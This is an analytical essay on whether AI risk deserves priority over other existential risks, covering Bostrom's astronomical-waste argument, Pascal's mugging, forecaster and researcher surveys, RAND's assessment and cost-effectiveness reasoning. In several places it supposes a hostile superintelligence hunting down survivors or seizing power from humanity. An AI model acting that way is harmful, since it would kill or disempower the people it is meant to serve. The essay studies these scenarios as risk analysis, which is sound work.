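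In 2010, a LessWrong commenter used the same exchange rate to value protection against disasters from which civilization would recover. Suppose a disaster would delay settlement by 10,000 years, and someone lowers its probability by ten percentage points. The expected saving is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 years. Dividing by a billion gives 0.000001, so the work is worth as much as cutting existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points. If "a 10% cut" instead means a tenth of a 20% risk, the probability falls by only two percentage points and the work is worth a fifth as much.

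The comparison leaves out the suffering of everyone who lives through the disaster, and it assumes that recovery is certain. If the collapse had a 1% chance of being permanent, the same ten-point cut would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is a thousand times the value of the time saved, so the result of the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely recovery is.

Bostrom's argument also depends on the universe being mostly unoccupied. If aliens already occupy most of it, humanity's extinction wastes much less. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) raised this problem but found no plausible argument that aliens are so widespread. Bostrom had partly allowed for it by counting only one supercluster, since a larger region is more likely to contain aliens.

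A more serious difficulty is the assumption that humanity would last for a billion years after escaping the present danger. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four if *r* is 20%. Removing all the risk from this century raises the expectation to five. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*, far short of a billion years. It could be billions of years only if something also made all the later centuries much safer. The early writers thought a Friendly AI would do that, so this difficulty weakens their case for putting AI first less than it would a case for deflecting one asteroid.

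Writers who put AI risk first had more trouble judging the value of whatever replaced humanity. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to use the stars, but an AI that did so might use them itself. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the parallel with asteroids. A strict utilitarian has to ask whether the AI's future would contain worthwhile lives, as it might if the AI filled the galaxy with happy machines rather than paperclips.

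Many people reject the utilitarian starting point and think morality concerns those who exist or will exist anyway, with no duty to create more people. Bostrom also considered this "person-affecting" view. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

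Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the settlement of space, and the benefit to them could be immense. But they would need the technology before they died of old age, so on this view speed matters as well as safety. With AI the two conflict directly, because the same machine might kill people now alive or extend their lives.

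The astronomical argument ranks existential risks as a group above everything else, but ranking AI above the other existential risks requires further reasons.

### Disasters that leave survivors

One reason for putting AI first is that most other disasters would leave somebody alive. A pathogen may never reach an isolated island, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, but a hostile superintelligence could search for survivors for as long as it took to find them. Some LessWrong members concluded that nuclear war and resource shortages were not really existential risks.

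*Other Existential Risks* (2010), the strongest criticism at the time of the case for putting AI risk first, rejected this conclusion, arguing that a permanent collapse would waste the same future. Its author was the LessWrong contributor who had complained that the institute never explained its dates in detail.

Readers then argued about whether a collapse would be permanent. One worried that people had already used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, which would leave a ruined civilization with too little cheap energy to rebuild. Others answered that survivors could grow fuel, build hydroelectric dams, and salvage refined copper and aluminium from the ruins. One reader claimed that no society with even colonial-era technology had ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level. He thought a collapse would last only if more than 99% of the population died. But past societies that collapsed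 had neighbours, and the whole industrial world has never failed at once.

By 2014, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into global catastrophic risks of every kind. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* that year, he told Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI that brief investigations of nearly all of them would be ready soon. Muehlhauser replied that their disagreement over existential and merely catastrophic risks mattered for how they spent their time. If nearly all the value lies in the far future, studying a disaster that humanity would certainly survive is mostly a distraction.

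AI stands out from other global risks if a superintelligence would be as capable and as hostile as the early writers feared. Anyone who doubts their claims about takeoff and default goals has no reason to accept this claim about AI's priority.

### Commercial incentives

AI is useful at every stage of its development, so companies and governments have reasons to keep improving it until it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Nobody has a similar incentive to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. A commenter on *Other Existential Risks* gave this difference as a main reason for putting AI first, arguing that work on AI would continue until somebody succeeded, while people have no comparable reward for causing a pandemic.

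In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) explained why markets would not correct the problem. Protection from extinction is a global public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Most of those who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay. A company that takes a risk with a powerful AI keeps the profit if all goes well, but the whole world shares the loss if it does not.

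Companies want AI that follows instructions, because customers will not pay for a product that attacks them. They therefore have a reason to fix any failure that shows up in normal use, but much less reason to guard against one that might appear only once, in a future system, especially if the precautions would let a competitor get ahead.

Commercial pressure distinguishes AI from asteroids and supervolcanoes more clearly than from other technologies. People burn fossil fuels because it is profitable, and companies invest in biotechnology because the techniques that could make a deadlier virus also make medicines, though the pressure may be most extreme for AI.

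### Neglect

In the draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) apologized for citing so little on his subject because, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite". Researchers could estimate asteroid risk from how often asteroids strike, and the risk of physics disasters from well-tested theory. Yudkowsky had neither kind of evidence for AI, and he thought this made an AI catastrophe more worrying. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to rule out the danger, but it does not make the danger greater.

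Neglect matters because the first work on a problem usually achieves the most. If each doubling of spending cuts a risk by the same number of percentage points, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. A dollar given to a problem that receives $1 million a year would then do a hundred times as much good as a dollar given to an equally serious and tractable problem that receives $100 million. Someone could therefore think nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe and still donate to research on AI risk.

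*Other Existential Risks* objected that all existential risks received very little attention, with no sign that AI received less than its fair share. Bostrom had similarly complained in 2002 that scholars had published more on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. The post also warned that people may neglect a problem because they know they can do nothing about it.

Shulman answered the first objection in the comments. He argued that work on smaller versions of other existential risks also helps with the existential versions. Governments prepare for ordinary epidemics, and much of what they learn would help against a disease that could kill everyone. They try to prevent nuclear war because it would certainly kill millions, whether or not it would end civilization. There were no smaller AI disasters to prompt similar work, although he saw the beginnings of it in the new field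 of machine ethics, which had gained interest partly because of military drones. He also noted that researchers had done little about the danger in the early decades of AI, when many of them expected to succeed soon.

This was the best argument for the institute in the exchange. It explains why AI risk in particular would receive too little work, and it does not depend on a forecast. But it applies only while AI risk is neglected. Each new recruit or dollar adds less as more people are persuaded, and the first harmful AI incidents would prompt the kind of smaller-scale work that Shulman said was missing.

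The warning about hopeless problems was harder to answer, because nobody could point to an AI that early safety research had made safer. One commenter thought it worth having at least a few people study an unknown risk well in advance, even if it turned out not to be the largest. That argument justifies a small institute, which was all that existed in 2010, but it doesn't justify putting AI ahead of everything else.

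### Friendly AI as protection against other risks

A safe superintelligence might also protect people from other global risks. It could design vaccines, watch for asteroids and stop wars, so making AI safe would do much to reduce the other risks too, whereas a defence against asteroids does nothing about pandemics.

In 2002 Bostrom urged people to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up the protective ones and slowing down the dangerous ones. He applied this to superintelligence in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. If superintelligence is possible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. A superintelligence that arrived before advanced nanotechnology could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both. He concluded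 that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would minimize the total risk.

The reasoning is easy to check with numbers. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. The chances of surviving are

superintelligence first: 1 − *s*

nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*)

If the risk of extinction from nanotechnology (*n*) is 20% and the risk from superintelligence (*s*) is 30%, humanity survives 70% of the time with superintelligence first and 56% of the time with nanotechnology first. Superintelligence first always gives a higher chance of survival, as long as *s* is the same in both cases. But developing superintelligence second would leave more time for safety research. If the extra years cut *s* from 30% to 10%, nanotechnology first gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, slightly better than 70%.

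So the right order depends on how much safety research would achieve in the time gained, and Bostrom's case for hurrying relies on his call for "great care". His advice to hurry is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that ten million years of delay mattered less than one percentage point of risk. He wanted to hurry to reduce the danger from other technologies in the meantime, not to avoid wasting starlight.

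*Other Existential Risks* agreed that a Friendly AI would be very desirable, but said human-level AI might be far away. If so, people would have to get through nearer dangers without AI's help, and anyone who neglected those dangers while waiting for it might not live to see it.

### A problem that must be solved eventually

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, argued that humanity could not survive in the long run without building a Friendly AI, so it might as well concentrate on that now. He reasoned that preventing a war would only delay extinction if people never solved this problem.

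Yudkowsky (2008) similarly ended his chapter by comparing civilization to a pen balanced on its tip, which must eventually fall one way or the other. Extinction is a stable state, and he thought an intelligence explosion would also bring the world into a lasting new state. He admitted that the argument had logical gaps. For example, a civilization might learn to control dangerous technology and stay roughly as it is.

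Even if the argument is right, it does little to establish when the work should be done. If AI will arrive in 2100 and safety research takes 20 years, people could spend the next several decades on nuclear weapons and start on AI in 2080. Waiting is much more dangerous if the research takes 60 years or the arrival date is unknown. *Other Existential Risks* treats Nesov's position with respect but argues that the harm from ignoring preventable near-term disasters outweighs the benefit of an early start. Nesov thought the opposite, and neither side had figures that could settle the disagreement.

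### The missing comparison

*Other Existential Risks* made its most damaging objection to all these arguments together. It understood the institute to be claiming that work on AI was the best way for a group of its size to prevent an existential catastrophe, and perhaps that donors could do nothing more cost-effective than support it. Both claims are comparative, so justifying them requires an estimate of what the same effort would achieve against AI and against the alternatives. The author knew of no such analysis and asked the institute to publish one if it existed.

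A reader called XiXiDu had prompted the post. He could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but could not tell whether its estimates had a sound basis, and he called the whole structure "a castle in the air". In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, he asked for formulas that would let readers enter their own numbers and compare AI with risks such as global warming. He did not expect the probabilities to survive academic review. His list of topics also included the possible harm from slowing AI research and the chance that AI would develop gradually. Someone correctly answered that many of the other existential risks had no numbers either. Without them, nobody could yet say which risk was the largest.

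Without a published comparison, readers had to decide whom to trust. Yudkowsky had told XiXiDu to read Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics and then talk to his own smart friends, whom he would find far below LessWrong's standards of rationality. *Other Existential Risks* called this an argument from authority and offered Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, as a counterexample. Grothendieck left his institute in 1970 and founded a group devoted to human survival, but he was hopeless at politics. Several commenters replied that Yudkowsky was claiming to be unusually rational, not unusually clever. That distinction is fair, but skill at judging interpretations of quantum mechanics is still weak evidence of skill at ranking global risks.

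The case depended heavily on how soon AI would arrive. In the comments, Shulman gave three reasons for assigning a good share of the probability to AI arriving in one to ten decades. The time left until 2100 was much longer than the history of AI, cheaper hardware would bring more experiments and researchers, and better brain scanning might reveal how intelligence works. These reasons make AI by 2100 more plausible, but they don't show how likely it is to go wrong or how much a donation would help.

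The author ended by recommending more research on every existential risk and admitted that this might be a mistake. The institute could reasonably say that AI deserved priority, but not with confidence, and claiming too much might put people off the whole subject. In February 2014 the author added a note saying that the organization had "evolved substantially since 2010" and that the criticisms no longer applied, but did not supply the missing comparison.

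### Pascal's mugging

Critics also suspected that the argument depended entirely on the vast stakes. If the future contains 10^38 lives per century, even a tiny chance of saving it seems to outweigh any ordinary good deed.

Yudkowsky himself gave this worry its best-known form in October 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. Each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

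The threat is almost certainly a lie. But someone who maximizes expected value has to pay whenever

*p* × *N* × (value of a life) > $5

where *p* is the chance that the threat is true and *N* is the number of people. Setting *p* at 10^−300 does not help, because *N* is far larger than 10^300. Nor do the usual rules for assigning probabilities solve the problem. They make a claim less likely the longer its shortest description is, and a few symbols are enough to describe a gigantic number. So *N* can grow much faster than *p* shrinks. Yudkowsky was sure that he would not pay, and equally sure that he had no good theory of why.

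Hanson suggested that because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, the probability *p* of being one of them should fall in proportion as *N* grows. Then *p* × *N* stays small, even when *N* is 3^^^^3. But applied consistently, this rule also makes it extremely unlikely that anyone alive today can affect 10^38 future lives, which the astronomical argument says they can do.

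Reasoning from vast stakes can also count against preventing human extinction. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* considered universes that a future civilization might create in a laboratory. Someone who expected those universes to contain more suffering than happiness might have reason to make human extinction more likely. This reasoning is a poor guide to action because a guess about laboratory universes can determine whether it supports preventing extinction or causing it.

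Others objected to the state of mind such arguments encourage. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post by Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, one reader saw talk of existential risk as an "invitation to fanaticism" based on extremely dubious forecasts. He quoted Bertrand Russell's advice that when a mistake would be disastrous, one should act only on what is probably true. An anonymous utilitarian replied that this rule would forbid contributing to cancer research, as well as most political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. The utilitarian also asked what probability "extremely dubious" meant, and the reader answered that a number would only give a false sense of precision.

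Russell's rule is too strict, but the critic had a point about numbers. Karnofsky made it more exactly in 2011, in a post on GiveWell's blog. He argued that a rough estimate of a charity's impact should change a donor's mind less than a careful one, and that the adjustment follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose most charities do about as much good as each other, with a spread of 1 around an average of 0. An estimate puts one charity at *X*, but the likely error in the estimate is also *X*. Weighting each source of information by the inverse of its squared error gives

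adjusted estimate = *X* / (1 + *X*²)

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim makes the charity look worse, because the uncertainty grows with the claim.

Karnofsky's method is a good answer to the mugger and to anyone who multiplies 10^38 lives by an invented probability. How far it applies to AI depends on the starting assumption. A bell curve with a spread of 1 practically rules out any charity that does a thousand times as much good as a typical one. If a few projects are that much better, as the eradication of smallpox probably was, the curve should have a longer tail and the discount should be smaller. Advocates can also reduce the discount by finding better evidence, which shrinks the error in their estimates.

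The early writers mainly replied that they had never claimed the probability of an AI disaster was tiny. In 2007 Shulman did say that even a very low estimate should make people look into AI, but he added that disaster was much likelier than an asteroid strike. In 2013 Yudkowsky disowned all arguments for existential risk work that multiply small probabilities by large stakes. He reasoned that if a danger had only a tiny chance of ending the world, there should be a likelier one to worry about instead.

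The reply holds for the chance of catastrophe but not for the chance that any one person prevents it, which is tiny for nearly everyone. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, an answer to the journalist Dylan Matthews, compares this second chance with the odds of swinging an American election, which it puts between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People do not consider campaigning irrational just because the odds are so low. The comparison works only if thousands of people working together would make a real difference, so that each has a small share of a substantial effect. In the 2000s, nobody could show that their combined chance of success was not also close to zero.

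### Counting only people alive today

Defenders have since made a case that avoids the astronomical numbers. Suppose that spending $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. If the effect were a thousand times smaller, the price would be $12,500 a life, still far below what rich countries pay to save a life.

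Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers already place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head, or $5,000 a year if spread over 20 years. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would justify a tenth of the money. Jones also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

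Shulman now makes a similar argument. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he says that the danger to people alive today is alarmingly high and that governments could reduce it at reasonable cost. He cites the American programme to track asteroids and comets as a success against an unlikely disaster. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* likewise holds that one can worry about AI on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, without accepting longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The economist Naudé wants his colleagues to study existential risk so that the topic does not lose credibility through the "Pascalian fanaticism of longtermism".

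Shulman's common-sense case will persuade many more people than Bostrom's, but it gives less support to the early writers' view that AI should come first. It also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If only living people count, a disaster that kills half of them is half as bad as one that kills them all, so AI loses most of the priority it had as the risk that leaves no survivors. It can still come first only if it is more likely than the other risks or cheaper to prevent.

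## How the risks compare when people put numbers on them

In July 2008, two years before *Other Existential Risks* asked for a comparison, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants filled in an informal survey with their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, 5% for extinction caused by nanotechnology weapons, 2% for extinction caused by the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for extinction caused by nuclear war. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

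The participants chose to spend four days in July discussing global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The form did not list climate change, which several participants named as an additional risk.

The survey is more useful for comparing how deadly participants expected each kind of disaster to be. For AI, the median estimate was 5% for a disaster that kills at least a billion people and also 5% for extinction. For nuclear war the two figures were 10% and 1%, and for natural pandemics 5% and 0.05%. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, while most other disasters would leave survivors. AI tied for the highest estimate of extinction but ranked below nuclear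 war and engineered pandemics as a cause of at least a billion deaths.

### Ord, the tournament and the AI researchers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, published the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all risks combined was 1 in 6. These are his own judgements after years of reading, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put pandemics ahead of AI but would leave nuclear war and climate change well behind both. His figures also cover permanent collapse and tyranny, so they are not strictly comparable with the Oxford figures for extinction.

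The most careful attempt came two years later, in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people work on the same questions for four months. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' judgement would produce figures both groups could accept.

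For most of the risks, that did not happen. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For engineered pandemics, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 100. The groups also disagreed about which risk was most likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity. The experts put AI first at 12%, with nuclear war at 8%, while the superforecasters put nuclear war first at 4%, with AI at about 2%.

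AI Impacts has surveyed far more people, but only about AI. In 2023 it asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

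*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, covers the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organizers removed those invited by mistake. The median had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

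The mean is higher than the median because a minority gives very high answers. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.6%. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave an answer of at least 25%.

| Who answered | Outcome and period | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | Not asked | 19% |
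| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction before 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | No figure | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction before 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | No figure | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

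### RAND's refusal

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) deliberately left such a table out of *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the nearest thing to an official comparison. The United States Congress ordered the assessment in 2022, and the research organization RAND carried it out. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The report gives frequencies where geology provides them. An eruption of the largest kind happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet arrives about once in 10 million years. The chance per century is therefore about 0.7% for the eruption and 0.001% for the asteroid, though humanity would probably survive the eruption.

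They found published estimates for nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no number for AI, calling the likelihood "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling behind any estimate. They also doubted that polling experts in a structured way would help with a risk this new. They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, which complicates any table that lists each risk separately, because a pandemic engineered with an AI's help would count as both an AI risk and a pandemic risk.

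Other researchers have ranked the risks despite this. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a study of AI, pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares, concludes that AI is probably the most dangerous of the four and also the hardest to assess. Both judgements may be right, but the difficulty of assessing AI is a reason to be less confident that it ranks first.

### Why the groups disagree

Much of the difference between estimates comes from who answers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of about 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those who worked on the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative subjects put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, a reader noted that its results were higher than most earlier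 estimates and that MIRI's staff gave much higher figures than everyone else. Before a Harvard event began, its audience gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to a slightly altered form of the AI Impacts question.

The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, who try to find out where money and effort do the most good and often worry about AI. About 9% of the superforecasters had been to one. Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who thinks AI will kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled.

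The wording of the questions also matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions because he thought they took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's organizer replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. But the 2024 answers depend heavily on phrasing. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right, and there is no obvious reason to expect answers about extinction to be more consistent.

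A researcher can also give AI a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about other things. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open question. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' own survey, 83% were seriously concerned about false information made by AI and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

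Four months of paid argument failed to bring the tournament's two groups together, and selection and wording do not explain why. Part of the reason is that the institute could reward people for persuading each other but could not score forecasts for 2100, so neither group could be shown to be right. Another reason is that superforecasters tend to start from how rarely anything similar has happened, while people who study AI are more likely to start from how it might happen.

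Suppose two people agree that the evidence is three times as likely if AI will wipe out humanity as if it won't. If one initially put the probability of that outcome at 0.1% and the other at 10%, they move to 0.3% and 25%. The gap between their estimates grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25, even though they agree about the evidence.

The institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12% (Rosenberg et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

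Some sceptics doubt the last step, from disaster to extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argued that people would be very hard to wipe out completely. In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor also trained in microbiology, said that making a deadly virus takes a long sequence of physical steps and one mistake can ruin the result. These are good reasons to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe. They matter less for AI Impacts' question, which also covers permanent loss of human power, because an AI could take that power without killing people.

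### Forecasts that nobody can check

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by collecting a few hundred days with that forecast and counting the wet ones, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. Even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the yearly risk. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. If the yearly chance were 1%, the probability of 80 years without nuclear use would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. If it were 0.1%, the probability would be about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one, although the estimates differ tenfold, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

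*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that have since been settled, on which experts and superforecasters did about equally well. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. This is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of AI risk, because many of them depend on slow progress. But someone who underestimates how fast AI improves could still be right that it won't kill anyone.

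Some researchers look for substitutes for the missing record. Freitas Groff (2023) collected groups of past events that an AI takeover might resemble and used their frequencies to set a starting probability, which he did not recommend treating as final. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys the alternatives, from opinion polls to fault trees, which break a disaster into the failures that would have to come before it. Every method has limits and relies on someone's judgement where data are lacking.

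In September 2026 the estimates became front-page news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects his figure and others, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving's figure comes from a series of twelve interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that the sample is not representative.

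Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Williams's claim meets that standard, since three years with neither a slowdown nor a catastrophe would count heavily against it. Hubinger's is harder to test, because he sees a 90% chance that no such catastrophe will happen. Still, people who refuse to give a number are making a judgement anyway, since a government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as though the risk were very small or impossible to reduce.

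Widespread agreement is also a weak check on these estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The typical answer was 10%, the same as the human researchers' latest median, and more reasoning barely changed it. But language models learn from what people write, so they may only be repeating published figures. People also repeat each other, and many of the people surveyed have read the same few books.

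A person's ranking of the risks deserves more trust than the probabilities they assign. Someone pessimistic by temperament will overestimate every risk but may still rank them in the same order. Both of the tournament's groups ranked AI as the top extinction risk, even though one group's figure was eight times the other's. Surveys that use different thresholds can't be compared this way. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

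### Why the largest risk may not come first

Suppose everyone agreed that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and an engineered pandemic 1%. A donor could still do more good by working on pandemics. If the same money would remove 0.1% of the AI risk or 1% of the pandemic risk, the gains are

AI: 0.001 × 5% = 0.005 percentage points

pandemics: 0.01 × 1% = 0.01 percentage points

Spending on the smaller risk is twice as cost-effective. None of the surveys asked how much of each risk a given sum would remove, which was the question raised in *Other Existential Risks*.

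Effective altruists usually break the question into importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours popularized a version in which the three multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources from an extra dollar)

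Suppose AI risk is five times as large as pandemic risk, but nobody is sure what would reduce it, so 1% more effort removes only a twentieth as large a share of AI risk as it would of pandemic risk. With equal budgets, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good on AI as on pandemics. It does more good on AI only if pandemic work already gets more than four times as much money as AI work.

RAND's lists of countermeasures suggest that AI risk really is less tractable than pandemic risk. For pandemics, Willis and colleagues listed vaccines, safer laboratories and faster development of treatments. For AI, they listed safe design, human oversight, a pause in development and the ability to roll systems back, but they wrote that no response or recovery measures were applicable, because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

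The neglect of AI risk was the institute's best argument in 2010, but that argument has weakened as the field has grown. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and Stephen McAleese estimated about 1,100 in 2025. If the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, a recruit in 2025 added about 36% as much as one in 2022. Private funding for nuclear security, meanwhile, fell. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field.

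Eleven hundred people is still a small number for a risk that half of the surveyed researchers put at 10% or more. Of those surveyed, 72% wanted more safety research. The work may also have become more tractable, since researchers can now run experiments on AI agents that the Singularity Institute could only imagine. So AI risk may still be underfunded, but a donor in 2026 can't argue that nobody is working on it.

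### When high risk lowers the stakes

Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction weakens the astronomical case for reducing existential risk, though people who think the risk is high tend to find that case strongest. If every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, removing all of this century's risk gains only one century, and removing a tenth of it gains a tenth of a century, whatever *r* is. A cut measured in percentage points is worth less when *r* is higher, because getting through the present century is worth 1/*r* centuries. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.01 × 6 centuries, or six years. At 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives a thousand years. Bostrom valued a one-point cut at ten million years.

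Ord would reply that the risk won't stay at 1 in 6. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. That would restore the astronomical case only if the later risk were tiny. To recover Bostrom's figure of ten million years, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century and stay there. Thorstad saw little reason to expect that. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but not from a hostile superintelligence. A Friendly AI might lower the risk enough, if one is possible and somebody builds it.

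A second reply is that even a 1% chance that later centuries will be that safe adds 1% of 10 million centuries, or 100,000 centuries, to the expected value of surviving this one. A constant risk of 1 in 6 gives only six centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore works only against people who are sure that the danger will last, and few people should be. But the reply multiplies a small and rather arbitrary probability by an enormous number, which many of the same people had promised not to do.

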